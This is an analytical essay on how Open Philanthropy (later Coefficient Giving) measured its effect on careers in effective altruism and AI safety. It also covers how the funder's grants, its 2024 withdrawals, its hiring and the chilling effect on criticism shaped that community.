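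Student groups were the clearest beneficiaries. Zabel's argument for paying organizers well relied partly on the survey's large differences between universities, which she took as a sign of how much organizers matter. According to Open Philanthropy, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the points for all 66 groups that respondents mentioned, or 53% after weighting.

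Organizers are only one possible explanation for that gap. The four groups were older than many others (some top universities had no group until 2016 or later), and their students may have been more likely to enter the field anyway. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said organizing had drawn them further in. This gives a funder another reason to support organizers, but it suggests ordinary members may have benefited less than the totals imply.

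In late 2024 Open Philanthropy still described student groups as "often very impactful", citing its older data and more recent evaluation work, while ending stipends for undergraduates. Oliver Habryka recalled staff telling him that university groups beat most other grants by a substantial margin. Ending the stipends was compatible with this view of the groups, because a student can credit a group with influencing them even if it would have been just as good with unpaid organizers.

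The survey results also supported outreach to teenagers. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been best for them. Many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study. Open Philanthropy recognized that people may remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were, but still considered the answers meaningful evidence for high-school outreach. The sample was also unlikely to include people who heard the ideas at 16 and disliked them.

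### Two career histories

Bergal could not publish the written survey answers, so she asked eight people whose work she considered valuable to describe how they came to do it. Claude, an AI model, summarized their stories. Two of the stories show what the table of influences leaves out.

Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science concurrently, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. He paused the doctorate for MATS in early 2023 and concluded there that the biggest problem was AI that appears to share its makers' goals while pursuing others. Nobody seemed to be testing for this, so he founded Apollo Research to do it.

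Rachel came to effective altruism in high school through friends and started a group at her university. She helped run retreats and then a futurism conference that had to change venues at the last minute. After a semester of studying AI safety, she decided research was not for her and worked as a web developer for a while. She ran the Manifest conference in 2024, then started another event, The Curve, which Bergal's team has funded.

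In a survey, Hobbhahn might have added one mention to the total for MATS. His history shows that he had been preparing for this work for years before he applied, so MATS did not recruit him to the field. It may still have had a large effect by giving him the time and contacts to notice a gap and start an organization. A count of influences would miss Rachel's detour from the field's usual path between two events. The skills she gained at the first were still useful at the second.

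The stories help explain how a program might change a career, and a funder can use them to decide what to ask in a larger study. They can't show how often such changes happen, because Bergal chose people who had succeeded. At least one of them, Max, later received a job offer from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy.

### What the surveys cannot show

A survey of people who entered the field can estimate how many of them attended a student group. A funder also needs to know how many group members entered the field, and how many of those would have done so without the group. If the groups that the 82 respondents named had 2,000 members in total, about 4% of those members ended up in the survey, but if they had 20,000, the share would be about 0.4%.

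In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose acknowledged that the 2020 data came mainly from success stories and included very little about people who had started toward this work and then turned away. Open Philanthropy had no comparison group of similar people who never encountered its grantees. A talented computer science student who worries about AI may be more likely both to join a student group and to enter AI safety without one.

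Open Philanthropy's method of finding respondents probably favored its own network. Some advisers worked at organizations the survey asked about. Someone who came to biosecurity through the army or a hospital, and never met anyone from the movement, was less likely to be recommended. People on the edge of the network also seemed somewhat less likely to respond, but the response rate was near 90%, so this can't have mattered much.

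Loyalty may have affected what respondents remembered. Many had friends at the listed organizations, and some may have hoped for grants from Open Philanthropy, which would read their answers. Open Philanthropy explicitly invited criticism, including vague impressions, and received some. Respondents reported more negative experiences with organizations and works associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. Of the respondents who expressed a positive or negative feeling about one unnamed item outside that group, only 17% were positive.

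Reports of harm made up less than 10% of the points for nearly all of the 34 items. But the survey missed people whom a bad meeting or an arrogant organizer had driven away entirely. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger open survey from the same year, asked separately what had harmed people's involvement in the movement. It could reach people on the movement's edges, but it also missed most of those who had left.

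New programs had little time to show results in the surveys. Open Philanthropy found that people often took two to four years after hearing of these ideas to become visible to its advisers. Rose thought most of the influences recorded in 2020 dated from 2015 to 2018. The online AI safety course began in 2021, so its five mentions in 2023 don't mean it was ineffective. The delay also makes the surveys less useful for current decisions about programs that have grown as fast as BlueDot.

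### How a 25% mention rate fits two different effects

Suppose all 82 people who named a student group in 2023 were right that it was one of their four main influences. The figures below for what would have happened without the groups are invented and assume that each career lasts ten years.

| | Large effect | Small effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who named a student group | 82 | 82 |
| Would never have entered the field without it | 60 | 4 |
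| Would have entered six months later | 22 | 78 |
| Person-years of work gained | 611 | 79 |

The gain is nearly eight times as large in the first case, but the survey result is 25% in both. This can happen even if respondents don't exaggerate. A student group can be where someone made their closest friends and first took AI risk seriously, even if a book or another group would have had the same effect a few months later.

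Respondents to the 2020 questionnaire were told that later questions would ask whether another event could have replaced each of their main influences. Such answers could narrow the range somewhat, though they can only be guesses. Open Philanthropy's published measures count a replaceable influence the same as an irreplaceable one.

### Following applicants near the cutoff

A better test would follow two groups of applicants for several years: those just above a selective program's cutoff and those just below it. MATS could do this with its waiting list. If the two groups differed mainly by luck at the start, a large difference in their later careers would probably be an effect of the program.

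One cohort would usually be too small to show whether a program had an effect. If a funder followed 60 people just above the cutoff and 60 just below it, and 50% of the first group and 35% of the second worked in the field, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would be about −2 to 32 points, so the program might have had no effect. With 240 people in each group, the interval would shrink to about 6 to 24 points. A funder that supports several programs could combine their cohorts to reach that size.

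The test measures the effect only on borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from a program than its best participants do. If rejected applicants join a similar program elsewhere, the comparison would show what one program adds to the others, and could understate what they achieve together. Student groups usually accept everyone, so they have no cutoff to study. A funder could instead randomly choose which of several suitable universities gets extra support first, then compare their students' careers.

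None of the team's main grantees appears to have published a comparison of this kind. BlueDot compared its participants' situations before and after the course, and MATS surveyed its alumni. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) reported assessing 86 case studies from the previous year. 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality used Open Philanthropy's 2020 questionnaire for their own evaluations, which gave them more detailed answers but no comparison group.

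The data for a first attempt may already exist. Both MATS and BlueDot rejected applicants in 2022, and by 2026 many of those people probably had public profiles listing their jobs. If the programs kept their rankings, Coefficient Giving could pay an outside researcher to look up the accepted and rejected applicants for a small fraction of what it spends on the programs each year.

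## How the funder's decisions shaped the community

When most of a movement's money comes from one funder, that funder affects which organizations people start, which ones survive, who works for whom, and what people are willing to say in public. The career surveys, in which people reported what had influenced them, could not capture these effects.

### Which projects people start

Founders learn from an open call what the funder will pay for. The first call for career projects from Coefficient Giving's health program drew 474 applications, far more than staff had expected. Many applicants must already have had projects, so the number doesn't show how many people started one in response to the call. But it suggests that a lot of people will describe their work in a funder's terms when asked.

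The AI teams at Coefficient Giving now choose some projects before anyone applies. Their wish list in May 2026 included a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying agreements about AI, and more specialized outside auditors. They also said grantmakers often do some "creative steering and reshaping" of proposals. Founders may welcome this, since the funder has seen hundreds of projects. But if the teams have misjudged what the field needs, several organizations will make the same mistake.

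A funder can also stop a project by showing no interest in it. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, described such a case in the discussion of Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He had spent years building ways for other donors to give, including the Lightspeed Grants program and software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy declined to fund this work, and Habryka stopped much of it after gathering from conversations with its staff that they thought it a waste of time.

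One reader thought it natural for Tallinn to pay, since the money being distributed was his. Habryka granted that the refusal was "not a crazy decision" but said that discouraging him from finding other donors had done more damage. Dustin Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if staff had done this, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost.

Open Philanthropy staff have warned against reading much into a rejection, because they turn down the vast majority of the projects they see, and for many reasons. The warning is fair, but applicants have little other information to judge by. Open Philanthropy never published the ranking of past grants that it used to set its funding bar.

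### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

On June 14, 2024, Berger relayed Good Ventures' announcement that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, the foundation would also stop adding new causes for a while. It said rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" because each new area took its leaders' time and energy. It added that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

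Neither organization published a list of what Good Ventures had dropped. A commenter listed wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, digital minds, and gene editing. According to Habryka, Good Ventures would also stop funding efforts to build up the rationalist community around LessWrong.

Grants that take up only five percent of a large funder's budget can still provide most of the money in a small field. Rethink Priorities had relied on the invertebrate and wild-animal grants for much of its work over the previous 18 months, including research on shrimp and farmed insects. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

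Moskovitz answered critics for hours under *An update from Good Ventures*, and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Habryka had guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Moskovitz and Cari Tuna either did not value the work or found it weird in ways that could harm them, for instance by damaging their reputation. Moskovitz at first called part of Habryka's explanation "basically right", then withdrew the comment because readers took it to be about reputation alone. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital".

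His first example was money to help insects. He had thought for a long time about whether it would do more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs, was still not convinced, and wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over. His second example came from San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years.

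Moskovitz also cited the Boudin case in response to the idea of giving a large sum to an independent organization and letting it fund the unusual projects. He had once proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. Habryka agreed that they would, but he still favored such an endowment because it would have put decisions in more hands, though he thought it was now too late.

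Habryka's main objection was that Good Ventures had gone beyond shortening its list of priorities. Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend a grant to Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety, which the foundation still funded. He called the new policy a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions, and said nobody could solve a problem as hard as AI risk if they would lose their funding for reaching certain answers. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to deal with individual grants, but could not tell in advance which ones he would regret. He also objected to the rationalist habit of judging a person's ideas separately from their other opinions, which he thought attracted people with fringe views. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it did good on balance.

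The two accounts overlap, because defending an unpopular grant takes a donor's time and energy, but they have different implications. If attention is the limit, another donor with time to spare can take over the dropped areas and little is lost. If Habryka is right, people who still have grants will learn to avoid the conclusions that led others to lose theirs, and a new donor for the dropped areas won't fix that.

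Berger apologized to the grantees for the surprise. He wrote that relying so heavily on one funder, especially for catastrophic risks, was "a structural risk". Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but disagreed that the change was huge.

Good Ventures partly reversed the decision in October 2025. Berger announced that it would again consider work on digital minds, and would look case by case at more right-of-center AI policy and at research on humanity's long-term future. The announcement did not mention the rationalist community. By then other donors had begun funding work on digital minds. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund had launched a consortium to pay for research fellowships,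 career changes and applied projects on AI consciousness and welfare. That is consistent with Moskovitz's hope that others would step in, although Open Philanthropy had paid part of Longview's running costs.

### Lightcone after the withdrawal

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw funding from Lightcone before Good Ventures' announcement. Two earlier grants, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, totaled $4.5 million over two years. The next two, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), totaled $2.96 million, also over two years. This included a $370,000 exit grant for Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and some exploratory projects.

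In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka dates Moskovitz's growing concern about reputation to between mid-2023 and early 2024. The exit grant may therefore have had a cause other than this concern. Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for all longtermist grants at the start of 2023, and Habryka made his last funding request a few months later.

FTX's collapse also hurt Lightcone. It returned about half of what it had received from the FTX Future Fund and spent another 15% on lawyers. Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million by 2024. Open Philanthropy was responsible for only part of that fall.

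Poor results do not seem to explain the withdrawal. Using the 2020 career survey, Open Philanthropy privately estimated the cost per point of influence at $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the EA Forum combined. Habryka, who later published these estimates, also published rounded counts from a 2023 survey question in which respondents chose their main influences from a list, and divided the counts by rough budgets.

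| Organization or program | Mentions in 2023 | Mentions per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | 5 |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | 6.8 |

Habryka called this "an abuse of numbers", and the differences are too small to rank the three. But the numbers do suggest that Lightcone was competitive with programs that Open Philanthropy kept funding. Habryka also said that most of the funder's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. That fits Good Ventures' statement that it was not judging the value of the work.

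Lightcone survived on gifts from individuals and from SFF. It had about $200,000 in the bank in late 2024, when it asked for $3 million, and donations over the following year covered its net spending of $3.1 million. LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in 2024. Lighthaven, the Berkeley hotel that Lightcone had bought and renovated for about $22.5 million, earned $3.2 million from events and cost $3.6 million to run, including interest. So Lightcone kept its venue, while Effective Ventures had to sell a similar one, Wytham Abbey. But Habryka still expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026.

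### Who works for whom

At a question session that Cotra and colleagues held in October 2023, a questioner called Open Philanthropy "the Harvard of EA orgs" and reported hearing leaders of other organizations complain that their best candidates kept going there. A staff member agreed that Open Philanthropy recruited more easily than many organizations, though perhaps less easily than the leading AI companies. The staff member also thought its hires had a rare mix of abilities and would be hard to replace.

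High pay is probably not the main attraction of working at Open Philanthropy. It aimed to pay at the 75th percentile among large foundations. After a questioner pointed out that some nonprofits paid technical AI safety researchers more, Open Philanthropy said it was already planning a new pay scale for technical staff. Influence over money is harder for other employers to match. Cotra said that grantmaking had made her better known among AI companies and policymakers than a doctorate and an academic job would have.

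People also leave the funder. Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson, who made its early grants for AI alignment, left for more direct work, and the funder took years to rebuild that team. Holden Karnofsky stopped approving grants to work on independent projects, including the rules AI companies set for their own dangerous models. James Snowden joined the funder from GiveWell, having earlier worked at CEA.

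This traffic gives grantmakers firsthand knowledge of the groups they fund, but it also means that the same few places supply organizers, grantees and grantmakers. In 2026 a Coefficient Giving grantmaker said that beginners could do the job well and named four people hired during or soon after university. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Two of the student groups that scored highest in the funder's 2020 survey were also at those universities. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that only a minority of its hires came through referrals or networking, and that it relied heavily on anonymized tests. Such tests can prevent favoritism toward friends, but they do little to widen the pool if most applicants learned about the field in similar groups.

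When Coefficient Giving hires someone another organization wanted, that organization's loss depends on whom it hires instead. Coefficient Giving says that when a strong candidate turns it down, it often makes one fewer hire. A small research group that loses a strong candidate to Coefficient Giving may have to do the same.

New staff did not describe pressure to conform. One said the hardest part of the job was the amount of responsibility, and that Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance team, had welcomed disagreement even before making a job offer. When asked, Open Philanthropy said that team would in general hire somewho opposed its grantees' proposals to restrict open-source AI, but might not hire someone who rejected its whole approach to AI policy without a persuasive alternative.

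### What grantees say in public

Grantees who criticize their main funder risk losing their next grant, or may at least believe they do. OllieBase gave this as one reason for disagreeing openly with Claire Zabel in 2023. In the 2024 discussion, an anonymous commenter reported that Open Philanthropy's staff had been told to stop working in the dropped areas, but refused to name sources in order to keep the account anonymous. At the 2023 question session, Linch, who had worked as a grantmaker, said one strain of the job was that people around a grantmaker are "heavily incentivized to manipulate you".

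The strongest evidence comes from Moskovitz, who wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended this effect and said he would try to reduce it. But he was relying on Habryka's account of how people had reacted to the withdrawals, so his statement is not independent evidence.

However, a good deal of criticism is public. In the comments on the 2024 announcement, people argued with the donor by name for days, and one commenter said they had heard grantees express frustration with Open Philanthropy for years, "along with a lot of praise". Habryka is the best-known critic and had already lost the grant, which made it safer for him to speak but also gave him a grievance. The hosts of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* called their episode with him one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but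 sent a written response.

Fear of criticism can also discourage the funder from explaining its decisions. Moskovitz complained that in effective altruist circles each explanation led to more fighting, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". Several readers thought this would backfire. One had heard people describe Open Philanthropy as a shady group that consulted only a few trusted friends, and expected outsiders to find that charge more believable as the funder explained less.

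Habryka has a similar complaint about another funder, SFF. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he says it adopted a rule that permanently barred anyone who did anything resembling advocacy of violence, or who told a joke in which a fictional character advocated it. He thought such rules made people afraid to speak. If so, grantees might still be afraid even if they could apply to a second large donor.

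Public comments can't show how common self-censorship is, because people who keep quiet leave no record. Researchers could anonymously survey current grantees, former grantees and people who never applied about whether they had held back criticism of the funder in the past year. If current grantees held back much more often than former ones, the grants would be a likely reason.

### Whether the funder led or followed

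A competing explanation is that AI advanced, people changed their minds, and the funder changed along with them. The order of events gives this some support.

| Date | Event | Who acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Cambridge reading groups grow into an online AI safety course | Community |
| March 2022 | Zabel puts recruitment for AI safety research first on her list for expansion | Funder |
| 2022 | Students start Harvard's AI safety team, with early support from Worldline | Community |
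| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy offers stipends to organizers of AI safety groups | Funder |
| Autumn 2022 | More than 230 students apply for the Harvard and MIT course | Community |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Outsiders |
| Autumn 2023 | Open Philanthropy renames the program | Funder |
| End of 2024 | Open Philanthropy stops taking applications from effective altruism groups | Funder |
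| 2025 | 80,000 Hours decides to concentrate on AI | Grantee |

AI safety groups were growing quickly before ChatGPT and a year before the renaming, so neither could have started the shift. Students at Harvard made the shift before Open Philanthropy's millions of dollars arrived. LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were discussing concerns about AI before Open Philanthropy existed. But Nick Beckstead already favored AI when he made the program's first large grants in 2017, and the students of 2022 joined a movement whose institutions had relied on that money for five years.

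LessWrong's income and readership moved in opposite directions. Many measures of activity peaked in 2023, which Habryka attributes largely to ChatGPT and to articles by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The number of users nearly doubled in 2025, when Good Ventures would no longer fund the site. Interest in AI can evidently grow without this funder's support. Engagement with CEA's programs fell in 2023, probably in part because of FTX, even though CEA kept its funding.

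Reading about AI is free, but running a course or a research fellowship takes money. The news can explain why more students wanted to learn about AI in 2023, but not why AI groups later got a well-funded organization of their own, Kairos, while forecasting clubs lost their funder.

A single survey of members' priorities is not enough to date the change. At the end of 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, more than a quarter of respondents to the EA Survey still gave global poverty the highest rating. Even a yearly series could mislead, because the average can change when people leave. If 300 of 1,000 members put AI first, 400 put poverty first, and 200 of the poverty group then leave, the share for AI rises from 30% to 37.5% although nobody has changed their mind. To distinguish changed minds from departures, a survey has to follow the same people and ask those who left why they did.

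In her 2022 memo, Zabel gave visible progress in AI as a reason to recruit differently, and many community members would have given the same reason for changing careers. If the funder and the community were both responding to that progress, the order in which they acted is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

Comparing groups with and without funding would give a better estimate of the funder's influence than comparing dates. In an invented example, student groups that received Open Philanthropy's stipends increased the share of their events about AI from 30% to 60%, while similar groups without stipends went from 30% to 50%. Both kinds of group saw the same news, so the funder could be responsible for about 10 points of the 30-point increase. That estimate might be too high if groups already interested in AI were more likely to apply for stipends.

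The 2024 withdrawals also help test whether members' attention follows money. Good Ventures said its reason for leaving was not that the work had lost value, so a later fall in interest in wild animals or digital minds would suggest that it does. Interest in digital minds did not fade. While the area was still mostly closed to Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, researchers held a workshop in Berkeley for about 30 leading thinkers, and new funders arrived. But advances in AI were making the subject more pressing, so interest in wild animals would be a fairer test.

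### Scott Alexander's question in 2026

Under Coefficient Giving's May 2026 post advertising jobs on its AI teams, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why organizations the funder likes still need more money when it has so much for AI safety. He had in mind Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He pointed out that SFF hires people like him for a month or two, and they move millions to groups like these based on common sense. If that is easy, he argued, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it is hard, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

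The grantmaker who replied pointed to the funding bar, the time it takes to consider new needs and renewals, and the fact that groups want other donors. Another reader added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year. So the examples were mostly grantees that could use more money, not groups the funder had missed.

The grantmaker replied that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of SFF's recipients generously, but that staff knew things that made them pessimistic about others. The grantmaker wondered whether SFF's temporary staff would have made the same decisions with more time. The new hires would also spend much of their time on strategy and finding founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. The reply weakens Alexander's dilemma, since quick judgments can work for well-known groups but fail for new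 ones. It does not explain why a well-known group should wait in a queue. A short check and a partial renewal would take little staff time, and Coefficient Giving did simplify its approvals that year.

One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF why each group had a funding gap. SFF could then fill gaps left by slow renewals and be more cautious about those left by bad reports. But SFF would start to follow Coefficient Giving's opinion, and part of SFF's value is that it forms its own.

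A more hostile reader argued that Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and that the funder should publicly examine what went wrong instead of trying to "monopolize more talent". A bad grant from a dominant funder does more damage than one from a small donor, because it involves more money and others may take it as an endorsement. This makes careful grantmaking more valuable, which is also a reason to hire the extra people.

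### Other funders

SFF is the most established alternative for catastrophic-risk groups. Several recommenders assess applications independently, and software that Lightcone helped build combines their views. By late 2024 SFF and others had used the system to distribute more than $100 million over five years. The Long-Term Future Fund mainly serves people whose funding needs are too small for Coefficient Giving, and its managers have said it is sometimes the only place people apply for much technical research. The fund isn't fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which has given money to EA Funds, the organization that runs it.

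Some of the people who help these funds choose grants also have close ties to applicants. About half of SFF's recommenders have had to recuse themselves when Lightcone applied, because they were friends with its staff. Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, so Lightcone never applied there. In a community this small, conflicts of interest may rule out some of the other donors when an organization loses its largest one.

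The largest new source of funding could be people who have made money in AI, including Anthropic employees. Coefficient Giving wrote in May 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through grants and investments.

Funding has become slightly less concentrated by one measure. Donors other than Good Ventures roughly doubled what they gave through Coefficient Giving or on its advice between 2024 and 2025, to about a fifth of the total. But funding may have become more concentrated in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving's commitments were on track to nearly triple in 2026. Its share would grow unless all other funders' combined giving also nearly tripled.

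Members of the movement helped create this dependence. Beckstead and others played down the option of taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and one of the others wrote in 2024 that he largely regretted doing so. Another commenter pointed out that most grants only cover a group's costs, which leaves nothing to spend on finding new donors. He suggested that 20–40% of Open Philanthropy's money could go toward expanding the donor base.

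The funder has also been looking for other donors. In its November newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) promoted an essay on why AI safety needs more philanthropists, and in December Coefficient Giving (2025) said its new name better reflected its work advising many donors. But new donors who rely on the same adviser diversify a field's funding more than its decision-making. Suppose Good Ventures gives $80 million of a field's $100 million, and new donors then add another $100 million. Good Ventures' share falls from 80% to 40%, but if $60 million of the new money follows Coefficient Giving's advice, its staff still direct $140 million of the $200 million, or 70%.

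Habryka therefore thought that a new donor with more than about $200 million should hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff into a separate organization. He doubted that those who stayed could ignore Moskovitz's wishes, even when spending someone else's money. Another commenter found this too pessimistic, since many think tanks began with one backer and gradually built a reputation of their own. Moskovitz said his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave the board or see it expanded. Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* page still listed him as a board member after he stepped down as head of Asana in 2025.
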